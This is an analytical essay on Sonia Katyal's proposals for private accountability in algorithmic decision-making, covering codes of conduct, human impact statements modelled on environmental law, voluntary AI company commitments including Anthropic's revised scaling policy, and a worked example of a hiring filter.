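# Sonia Katyal on algorithmic impact statements and codes of conduct

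## Why Katyal looked to companies as well as the state

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of an algorithm's likely effects on people. Companies and public agencies use algorithms to rank job applicants, set prices, grant credit and allot benefits. An assessment is meant to find out, ideally before anyone relies on the algorithm, whether some groups will fare worse under it than others. Much of the thinking behind these assessments comes from environmental law. Assessments differ in who writes them, who reads them, and whether anything has to change as a result.

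Sonia Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one such design. According to her American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile, her field is the overlap of technology, intellectual property and civil rights.

Katyal makes the proposal in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 UCLA Law Review article. She uses "private accountability" to mean checks on algorithms that arise inside companies and industries rather than from public regulation. About half of the article describes how algorithms come to treat groups unequally and why American law has trouble responding. The rest discusses what companies and their employees could do about it.

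### Discrimination without intent

Many of the systems that worry Katyal rely on machine learning. To pick out good job applicants, a programmer supplies records of past cases with known outcomes instead of writing a rule, and the software searches for a formula that reproduces those outcomes from the other facts in the records. The company then applies the formula to new applicants. The procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect ability from patterns that reflect how employers used to behave.

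Katyal borrows an example from the AI Now Institute, a research group, of a model that predicts career success from promotion records in an industry that has systematically promoted men. Even if the records are perfectly accurate, the model will favour men. Deleting the column for gender may not help, because other facts can stand in for it. Even a seemingly neutral fact such as length of tenure can do so, because women who leave work to raise children lower the average tenure for women as a group.

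A different problem arises when a group is small. Jeremy Kun, a mathematician whom Katyal quotes, points out that a model with 85 percent accuracy on Americans could be wrong about the entire Black population and still look very good. This is possible because Black Americans are around 13 percent of the population. An engineer who checks only the overall accuracy would not notice the errors.

In legal terms, a rule or practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group, such as a racial minority or people with disabilities. Katyal relies heavily on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review article in which Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst conclude that this kind of discrimination is almost always unintentional. It emerges from the use of an algorithm, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court.

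Katyal's most concrete example is a student named Kyle Behm, whose story she takes from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Behm had taken time off from college for treatment for bipolar disorder. When he returned to his studies and looked for work, employers repeatedly turned him down without an interview. One of the jobs was a part-time post at a large supermarket chain, according to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*. Behm traced the rejections to a personality test that graded applicants on traits such as agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. His father, a lawyer, found that a number of corporations used such tests, possibly in breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

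Katyal does not say that anyone built Behm's test from past hiring records, so the case is better evidence of what happened than of how it happened. If a test maker had tuned the scoring to the answers of employees whom companies had kept on, and few of those employees had a history of mental illness, then answers typical of people with such a history would tend to score badly, even if no one had decided to exclude them.

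The case does show clearly why such an error can last. O'Neil compares Behm with a basketball player whom the Los Angeles Lakers pass over because of their data. The Lakers will notice if the player becomes a star elsewhere, and they can then re-examine their model. But the companies that rejected Behm will probably never hear of it if he becomes an excellent employee somewhere else, and they don't have much reason to find out, since a minimum-wage worker is worth little to them.

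### The argument for looking inside companies

Katyal starts from the fact that private firms now make many of the decisions on which people's civil rights depend in practice, including those about employment, education, insurance, travel and contracts. She describes an Atlanta man who came home from his honeymoon in 2012 to find that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. He had not defaulted on anything. The company explained that other customers who used their cards where he had recently shopped had poor repayment records. Katyal writes that no federal law lets consumers challenge this kind of generalisation, as opposed to a false entry in a credit report.

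Her next claim is that existing law deals poorly with such decisions, and the reason is different in each branch of it.

Employment discrimination is hard to prove under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A plaintiff who cannot show intent has to argue disparate impact, and an employer can answer that the practice is a business necessity because it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to make such predictions, so, as Barocas and Selbst explain, a model may pass the legal test even when its correlations reflect past prejudice. An employer who tries to correct the problem by adjusting results with race in mind may face a claim from the people disadvantaged by the change, as the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* showed.

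Privacy law also leaves a gap. The United States has no general right to data protection like the European Union's, only a patchwork of federal and state statutes, and it relies on notice and consent, which do little to protect people from inferences drawn from their data. The retailer Target, for example, predicted from shopping data that a teenager was pregnant before her family knew. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, whom Katyal cites, observe that Target had not collected this fact from anyone, so it had no duty to notify the customer that it was using it.

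Due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to contest a decision, is the strongest of the three where it applies, but it binds only the government. Katyal's later essay *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor brought in a proprietary algorithm. She challenged the cut on due process grounds, and the court agreed because the vendor had given no information about the factors in the algorithm. She would have had no such constitutional claim against a private insurer that made the same cut.

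Secrecy makes each of these weaknesses worse. People often do not know that an algorithm has sorted them. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that allowed employers to show job advertisements only to men, and its lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Those who do suspect something run into trade secret law, which protects information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Katyal argues that software companies rely on this protection partly because the Supreme Court has cut back patents on software and copyright covers only the precise wording of code. She adds that an outsider cannot tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosure might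 destroy the secret, so in practice companies just assert the protection.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after citing his high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed his answers. Loomis could at least invoke due process, because he was facing the state, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, reasoning that he could check whether his answers were accurate. Katyal objects that he still could not find out how much each answer had counted.

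Katyal's last premise is the "current reluctance" of state and federal legislators to deal with AI. In 2012 President Obama proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights that would have let people challenge and correct data behind decisions on credit or insurance, but Congress never acted on it. Katyal relies on a July 2017 magazine report to show the Trump administration's lack of interest.

Katyal therefore concludes that accountability must come from within industry as well as from the state.

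### What Katyal means by endogeneity

Katyal calls this "endogeneity". She doesn't formally define the term, but the context makes clear that some civil rights enforcement would start inside the organisations that build and use algorithms, rather than with a regulator or a court. For example, an engineer might compare error rates across racial groups before a product goes on sale. Katyal wants more of this mainly because insiders can inspect the data and code, which the public usually cannot do.

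Scholarship on civil rights law uses the same word much less hopefully. Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) presents a theory of endogeneity in which companies respond to discrimination law by setting up policies and procedures, and judges gradually come to treat those as compliance. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, the resulting practices appear to forbid discrimination but "do little to change discrimination on the ground". Katyal and Edelman both describe company practices shaping the law, but they expect very different results. The essay leaves open when such symbolic structures might be effective, and Katyal's proposals need a good answer to that question.

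### How much the argument establishes

If Katyal is right about private power, weak law and secrecy, then outside checks on algorithms are poor. But to conclude that companies' own checks are any better, she would also need the premise that companies can find discrimination in their own systems and have sufficient reason to correct it.

Companies are plausibly able to catch problems in their own algorithms, because they hold the data and can examine a model before it harms anyone. Checking early is important because, as Katyal notes, the quality of data is often difficult to improve after the fact. It is less clear that a company can do this when it buys a scoring tool from another firm that keeps the tool's workings secret, an arrangement that 99% Invisible describes as common. An employer using such a tool may know little more about it than the applicant does.

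The second half of the argument is thin, and Behm's case counts against it. O'Neil says nobody corrected the test because the companies using it were content with the results. Katyal concedes that firms have limited incentives to examine technologies that are "both profitable and powerful". She is optimistic because industry and computer scientists were paying attention to self-regulation and because of the number of new organisations devoted to it, but this is evidence of interest, not yet of results. Her account of Facebook suggests that outside pressure was a major reason the company changed its policy. After journalists revealed in October 2016 that advertisers could exclude users by "ethnic affinity", Facebook first defended the categories and then, three months later, removed them for housing, credit and employment advertisements.

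The article also describes outsiders who found racial disparities without seeing any code. In 2013 federal agencies reached an $80 million settlement with Ally Financial, a car lender, over higher dealer markups on loans to minority borrowers. The agencies had estimated each borrower's likely race from surname and location and compared what people paid. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of some 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, checked who was charged with new crimes over two years, and found that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Both inquiries depended on access to results for large numbers of people, which a rejected job applicant does not have. Secrecy about outcomes may therefore be a bigger obstacle than secrecy about source code, and a law could require companies to disclose outcomes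 without exposing the code. Katyal is sympathetic to this idea and endorses the legal scholar Anupam Chander's call for transparency of inputs and outputs.

Her premise about legislators, unlike her others, is specific to American politics around 2018 and 2019. The European Union's data protection law had already taken effect in May 2018, as she reports, and some American legislatures have acted since. Where a legislature acts, this reason for turning to companies weakens, although the imbalance of information remains.

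Katyal seems to treat private accountability as a second-best option, at a time when she saw little prospect of greater government regulation. Her introduction calls such regulation desirable. She does write that society must look elsewhere instead of "looking to the government", but in the next paragraph she says that government intervention "would be much more effective". The three private tools she offers are codes of conduct for the people who design algorithms, impact statements in which companies examine the effects of their own systems, and legal protection for employees who blow the whistle.

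## Codes of conduct and voluntary transparency

Katyal begins by arguing that computer scientists and software engineers lack "a concrete, user-friendly, ethical platform" for making design decisions. Someone building a hiring model, for instance, may have to decide whether to count length of tenure and may never ask whom that puts at a disadvantage. She suggests that this gap has let algorithms spread with little recognition of their effects on the poor and on protected groups. A code of conduct, meaning a written set of duties that a profession, industry or company adopts for its own members or staff, could fill part of the gap. Katyal says only that restoring "some modicum of ethical decisionmaking" may be one part of the solution.

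### The codes and tools she had in mind

Her most detailed example comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing. In 2017 its US policy council published seven principles for algorithms:

- awareness of possible bias in their design, implementation and use
- a way for individuals to question harmful decisions and obtain redress
- responsibility for an algorithm's decisions on the part of whoever uses it
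- explanations of both the general procedure and particular decisions
- a description of where the training data came from and what bias its collection may have introduced
- records of models, data and decisions that make an audit possible
- rigorous testing to avoid discriminatory harm

An engineer working alone could follow some of the principles Katyal summarises, for example by describing the data, but a redress procedure for rejected job applicants needs staff, money and a manager's approval. As she summarises them, the principles also don't include a threshold, such as how large a gap in error rates between two groups should stop a launch.

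The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest organisation for technical professionals, published the report *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016. It calls for systems that "embed relevant human norms and values". The measures Katyal picks out include review boards, multidisciplinary ethics committees, ethics teaching for engineers, and software called "algorithmic guardians" that would help people track and control the information they share. She discloses in a footnote that she belongs to the IEEE's working group on algorithmic bias.

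Katyal's third text is the British Computer Society's code, which she takes from the IEEE report. Members must have regard for the rights of third parties, promote equal access to information technology, and work without discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, religion, age or disability. This is the clearest duty in the three texts, but it concerns how members conduct their professional activities, so it is unclear whether a developer would breach it by unknowingly building a model that has a disparate impact.

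Katyal expects more from software than from any of these texts. Companies were building tools into data management systems that show which facts a model relies on, flag changes in data or policy, keep records for auditors, and mask or anonymise personal information. An audit trail doesn't depend on a developer remembering a principle, although somebody still has to read it. Her source for all of these tools is the chief executive of Immuta, a company working on such tools, so her optimism here rests on an interested party's account.

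Katyal also thinks that certification could develop in time, using technical methods described by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors. One method is to withhold the protected trait from the model. Another is statistical parity, selecting people from each group at the same rate. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, so a certificate would mean little unless its issuer stated which test it used. She calls the methods imperfect and does not say who would issue certificates or what a company would lose by failing.

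Katyal argues that ethical principles have to spread beyond computing to professional bodies in health, finance and government. She thinks they work best when regulators take part, but considers them worth serious attention even without regulators.

### Who has to follow a code, and who would notice a breach

Katyal discusses professional codes and companies' own efforts together, but they work quite differently. A professional code applies to individual members of an association. *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a set of university course notes by Kremer, describes how associations combined a code with an ethics review board and the threat of sanctions, partly to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. Colleagues and managers are the people most likely to see a breach. An association can expel a member, but software developers can generally work without belonging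 to one.

A company's published policy covers the company and its staff. Managers can enforce it against employees, but the company's leaders can also rewrite it, and outsiders usually learn of a breach only if someone inside discloses it. When a company makes a commitment to a government, officials can at least ask what it has done. But unless the company also agrees to report, they may know no more than the public does, and a voluntary commitment usually carries no penalty of its own.

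A job applicant like Kyle Behm is not a party to any of these arrangements, and the codes may leave out his interests. Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, analysed ten codes from professional associations, including the ACM and the IEEE, and five from companies. They argue that the codes confuse customers with society and can put customers' concerns above those of vulnerable people. The words "consumer", "customer" and "client" and their variants appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the association codes, although the two sets had a similar total length.

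The counts alone are weak evidence. One data broker, Acxiom, used "consumer" more than any other author, and words for people in general were about equally frequent in both sets. The argument still fits Behm's case, because the customer for a personality test is the employer, and a vendor that puts its customers first has no particular reason to look after the applicants. Washington and Kuo also found that the codes contained little about the organisations that employ technologists. Some of the advice suited a consultant who can turn down work, but many technologists have an employer with the final say.

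### Whether the ACM code changed decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. The experiment used the ACM's general Code of Ethics, which is separate from the seven principles on algorithms. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the backbone was "strong ethical standards". All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, drawn from a programmers' forum and an earlier study of corporate codes. For each, they chose one of two actions or answered that they were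 unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or for professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut emissions only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues is good evidence that showing developers a code once does little, but it doesn't establish much more. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general reminder. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of 29 students with the code chose the first option, against 15 of 34 without it. The professionals differed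 in the same direction, though by less, and both differences could be chance. No participant faced a review board or any other consequence, and the topics from the forum did not include discrimination by algorithms. Of the earlier experiments in other fields that the paper cites, six found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two found no effect.

Two other results are relevant to Katyal's hopes. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code of ethics, which suggests that such codes have not fully spread even within computing. When the researchers asked about news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. These students may have been more conscientious to begin with, but a well-known case may also teach developers more than a principle does. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers,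 still called maintaining an up-to-date code "an admirable thing for ACM to do" in his university's announcement (NC State, 2018).

Later work mostly supports the same conclusion. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review, cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. A survey of software workers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), suggests one reason. Of 22 respondents who prioritized release deadlines, 14 said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 who prioritized investors' expectations. These groups are very small, and the survey did not test a code of conduct. Just under a third of respondents always knew how their code affected the people who would use the product, and developers who cannot see those effects will have trouble applying even a well-written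 principle.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) adds that some questions, such as whether to build a product at all, are a matter of business ethics rather than the individual developer's responsibility. The company's promises are the ones that matter on those questions.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, publishing reports on their limits and studying their risks to society. The government created no system for monitoring the promises and no penalties for breaking them.

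In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI the highest at 83.3 percent and Apple the lowest at 13.3 percent.

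Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The abstract gives the average as 17 percent and the results section as 22.9 percent; the scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned those points only because they made no such products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives.

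These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and there are good reasons not to publish every detail of a security system. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Still, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. That is a serious failing for a proposal like Katyal's, which aims to reduce the imbalance of information between companies and the public.

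The commitments are especially weak on discrimination. The title of the seventh mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but the sentence stating what companies would do refers to trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. Wang and colleagues derived their four indicators from that sentence, so a company could earn full marks on this commitment without comparing its error rates across racial groups. They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require disclosure, for example through a report six months after signing.

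### Anthropic's change to its commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, rather than discrimination. It is relevant here because Anthropic has documented its revisions to the policy unusually well. The original version tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

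On February 24, 2026, the company dropped that commitment. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that existing safeguards stayed in place.

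In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), emphasizes competition most: if one developer paused and others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges there that this situation "has not yet arisen".

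The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made future coordination with other companies and governments harder. The original wording was firm: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, so the dispute is largely about whether the company should answer for making the promise.

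Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed for competitors who did not adopt similar safeguards. He accepts, however, that people could easily get the impression of a binding pledge and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". His defence may justify the revision, but it concedes what matters most for private accountability, which is that the company that stood to lose from a pause could also cancel the commitment.

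The policy had effects while it was in force. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. He thinks this is partly because the policy gave departments with different priorities a shared goal and a designated officer to coordinate them. This is an insider's account, but it describes a much stronger mechanism than the ACM experiment, where developers read a code and nobody followed up. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund report that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

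Outsiders still depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests it finished three days late. Williams and Freund observe that under the February version the company still set its own goals and judged its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

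## The human impact statement and its models in environmental law

Katyal's second tool, the human impact statement, covers a single algorithm, whereas codes of conduct state general duties. In the statement, a company describes how the algorithm affects different groups and which alternatives it considered. Katyal arrives at the idea by contrasting big data with Title VII, which treats discrimination on protected grounds as something to eliminate entirely. With big data, she argues, some disparate impact may always be present, so the practical question is how far a company can reduce it.

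### What Katyal borrowed

Katyal's main model for the human impact statement is the environmental impact statement, the report that US federal law requires before major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. In it, the agency describes the expected damage and compares other ways of reaching its goal. She stresses that the report also considers whether one group would bear a disproportionate share of the harm. California has its own review statute, the California Environmental Quality Act.

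Some states apply the same idea to criminal law. When a bill would create or change a crime, a racial impact statement estimates how it would affect the prison population and whether minority groups would bear more of the burden. Eleven states had adopted or considered such statements by 2014. The statements are informational, so legislators can pass a bill whatever the forecast. Arkansas, Wisconsin and Kentucky considered requiring lawmakers to explain their decision if they went ahead.

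The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary, identify the risks to individuals and list measures to reduce them. This model is closest to Katyal's purpose because it binds private companies as well as public bodies.

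She also draws on other scholars' proposals. The name "human impact statement" follows Marc Roark's *Human Impact Statements* (2015). A Roark paper described in Planetizen's *What Property Professors Are Writing About* suggests that governments write a "homeless impact statement" before actions such as redeveloping the site of a tent city, so that policymakers consider alternatives. Nicholas Diakopoulos and colleagues proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms, with questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch.

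The most detailed proposal, in Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2018), concerns predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Selbst would require police departments to evaluate the effectiveness and discriminatory effects of all the available technologies, and to let the public comment. He argues that a department focused on crime control has no incentive to spend money on these questions unless a rule requires it.

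### Katyal's design

Katyal's statement has three core elements. The first is a substantive commitment to accountability and non-discrimination, not just a promise to follow a procedure. The second is a division of labour in which a "controller" is responsible for compliance and the programmer is responsible for the algorithm and how it handles data. The third is a thorough review of the algorithm and its training data, both before and after the company puts the algorithm to use.

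For the ex ante review she lists six criteria. The company should:

1. identify the populations that the algorithm may affect and determine their race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, national origin or other status
2. identify how uncertainty or statistical error affects different groups
3. study whether the decision will have an adverse impact on a group
4. explore whether reasonable, less discriminatory alternatives or means of mitigation exist, including new target variables, other data and new methods of assessment
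5. consider each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare their merits
6. identify its preferred alternative and explain the choice

Katyal drew the list from several sources. She credits the question about error to Diakopoulos and colleagues. The questions about affected populations and adverse impact come from work on environmental justice, by way of Roark, and the last two criteria follow Selbst's adaptation of the federal environmental regulations.

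Katyal says much less about the ex post review. She says it should use rigorous techniques to improve the system's accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency, and discuss technical safeguards that the model does not yet include. She gives no timetable for the review and does not say how large a disparity would trigger a correction.

Her list also omits the alternative of taking no action, which Selbst kept from environmental law. For a police department, this means comparing the software with not buying any. The comparison matters because, as Selbst reports, two rigorous evaluations of predictive policing, in Chicago and Shreveport, found no benefit over traditional methods. Katyal asks the company to explain its selection "among several different algorithmic design choices", which an employer could do fully without asking whether it needs a hiring algorithm at all.

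### A worked example

In this invented example, an employer wants software to decide which applicants get an interview. It tries two filters on 1,000 past applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It had interviewed all of them, and it counts those who did well as qualified.

| | Original filter | Alternative filter |
|---|---|---|
| Group A advanced (of 600) | 300 (50%) | 264 (44%) |
| Group B advanced (of 400) | 120 (30%) | 156 (39%) |
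| B's rate divided by A's | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Qualified, of the 420 advanced | 340 | 334 |

Under Katyal's list, the company first writes down who the applicants are and how it knows. It may have asked for their race and sex, or estimated race from surnames and addresses as the federal agencies did in the Ally case. It probably has no record of sexual orientation or of a history of mental illness. An applicant like Kyle Behm would then belong to a group the statement does not mention, and the company should admit that gap.

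The company should next report the margin of error. If these 1,000 people are typical of future applicants, the 20-point gap under the original filter could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 26 points. The 5-point gap under the alternative could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 11 points, so the company cannot promise that the disparity has gone. It should also report how many qualified people each filter rejects in each group, because a filter can make many more of these mistakes in one group than in the other, and the totals in the table do not show this.

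The entry on adverse impact compares the rates at which the two groups reach an interview. Under the original filter, 120 members of group B reached one, but 200 would have if they had advanced at group A's rate, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The original filter falls below that threshold, and the alternative is above it.

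The company then describes the alternative and the search that led to it. Perhaps the original filter counted length of tenure and the alternative does not. The company should also record what else it tried, such as training the filter to predict scores on a work sample instead of past promotions.

The alternative advances 36 more people from group B and 36 fewer from group A. The share of qualified people among those advanced falls from 81.0 to 79.5 percent, a difference of six people out of 420. This difference is small and could be due to chance. It also depends on the judgement of the interviewers, who may have been prejudiced.

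Finally, the company names the filter it prefers and gives its reasons. It could choose the alternative because a few wasted interviews matter little compared with 36 more chances for group B, or keep the original because it wants the most accurate filter. Katyal's criteria do not include a rule for weighing accuracy against equality, so two companies could write identical analyses, reach opposite decisions and both complete the statement properly. Any limit the statement places on the choice must therefore come from her substantive commitment.

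### Whether environmental law requires a better result

Katyal contrasts racial impact statements, which only inform, with environmental ones, which she says "require certain actions to be taken in response to an adverse impact". This is wrong for federal environmental impact statements. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the point in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State. The Forest Service's study predicted that development around the resort could pollute the air and reduce the winter range of a mule deer herd. An appeals court held that the agency had to develop measures against the damage before granting a permit, but the Supreme Court held that the law does not require this.

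The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the agency had to discuss such measures in reasonable detail but did not have to adopt them. After following the procedure, the agency could lawfully have decided that skiing justified the loss of the entire herd. The Court wrote that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". By the same standard, the employer in the example could publish the ratio of 0.60, discuss the alternative and keep the original filter.

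The Court still called the procedures "almost certain" to affect what agencies decide, because officials must look at the consequences before committing resources and outsiders can comment on a published draft. Selbst likewise calls his own proposal "primarily procedural" and accepts that it would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate.

The California Environmental Quality Act goes further. Under it, a public agency should not approve a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce them. If no feasible measure is enough, the agency can still approve the project if it finds that the benefits outweigh the damage. A similar rule for hiring would require the employer to adopt the alternative filter unless it could show that losing six qualified candidates in 420 made that filter unworkable.

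Katyal does not borrow this rule. To illustrate a substantive commitment, she quotes a passage on the fair treatment of all races, cultures and income levels, and attributes it to California's "Quality Review Act". The citation is to section 71110 of the California Public Resources Code, which requires the California Environmental Protection Agency, when designing its mission, to run its own programmes fairly. The section does not bind companies. It belongs to a separate part of the code on environmental justice, not to the environmental review act, which begins at section 21000.

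The error matters because Katyal builds on the passage to argue that a statement assuring the public of a commitment to fairness and accountability "would go a long way" towards setting expectations for industry. Without a rule about when a company must accept a less discriminatory alternative, that commitment is another voluntary promise, with the same weaknesses as those made to the White House. Her criteria could support a much firmer commitment. A company could bind itself in advance to choose the least discriminatory filter that loses no more than, say, two percent of qualified candidates. The alternative in the example would meet this limit, since it loses 1.8 percent.

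### The controller is not an independent overseer

Katyal wants a "healthy separation" between an algorithm's designers and the people responsible for minimising disparate impact. This is sensible, since someone who has spent months on a filter is badly placed to judge it. But the GDPR's controller is the wrong model for this separation. She describes the controller as separate from the organisation that processes the data. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

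An employer that buys a hiring filter and decides how to use it will normally be the controller under the GDPR, and the vendor that runs the software may be its processor. The GDPR makes the controller responsible because it is in charge. But the controller is also the party that wants the filter, so giving it oversight leaves the decision with the employer.

The data protection officer, whom Katyal mentions as working with the controller, is closer to what she has in mind. This officer advises the organisation and monitors its compliance, and the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do this. An equivalent for hiring algorithms might be a reviewer who does not report to the product's manager. Katyal does not say whether her compliance staff could delay a launch, a power that would matter more than their title. They could not work entirely apart from the engineers, because she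 also expects engineers to explain their design choices in the statement.

### Correcting a model already in use

A company that discovers a disparity after launch has a legal problem it would not have had earlier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven refused to certify the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because using them would have had a disparate impact by race. The Supreme Court held that this refusal was itself disparate treatment (intentionally unequal treatment) of the white firefighters who might have been promoted. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Katyal's summary refers to liability for disparate treatment instead, but the passage she quotes from Barocas and Selbst gives the test correctly.

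Barocas and Selbst conclude that an employer may look for discriminatory effects while designing a test, but once it uses a model to make hiring decisions, it must meet this high threshold before correcting anything. They add that employers will usually discover a disparate impact only after someone complains. On this reading, the ex ante half of Katyal's statement is much more valuable than the other half. The employer in the example can choose the alternative filter before launch with relatively little risk. If it first advances 300 people from group A and then reruns the selection, 36 of them could lose interviews they had already won and would then resemble the New Haven firefighters.

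*Ricci* may be less of an obstacle when a company changes a filter only for future applicants. New Haven discarded results that particular people had already earned, whereas a new filter for next year's applicants takes nothing from anyone already selected. Barocas and Selbst do not make this distinction in the passage Katyal quotes, and an employer could not be sure a court would accept it.

A good impact statement could also help the employer meet the threshold, because it documents both the disparity and a workable alternative. But it would also help a rejected applicant who sued, so the employer has a reason not to be too candid in it.

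### Changes in federal law since 2019

The regulation behind Katyal's fifth criterion no longer exists. The version she used, from the Code of Federal Regulations, required agencies to "devote substantial treatment to each alternative considered in detail" so that reviewers could compare them. A later version had already weakened this to "discuss each alternative" and required agencies to limit themselves to a reasonable number.

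The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, then removed the whole set of regulations, which it had issued in 1978 under an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. The removal took effect in April 2025, and the council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made it final on January 8, 2026.

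The statute itself still requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement for major actions with significant effects, and to study and describe technically and economically feasible alternatives. Many agencies now follow their own procedures. Courts also review their work less strictly, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to give agencies "substantial deference". The Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits had been taking more and more time to prepare longer and longer statements.

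Companies can still use Katyal's criterion, which never had legal force for private algorithms. But she can no longer point to a single federal rulebook as a working example of the detail she wants. Her design could also produce the long documents the Court complained about, since companies might write defensively for fear of being sued.

Changes to civil rights enforcement affect her proposal more directly. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had taken an unconstitutional approach to disparate impact. The texts it rejected include the commission's guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for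 review.

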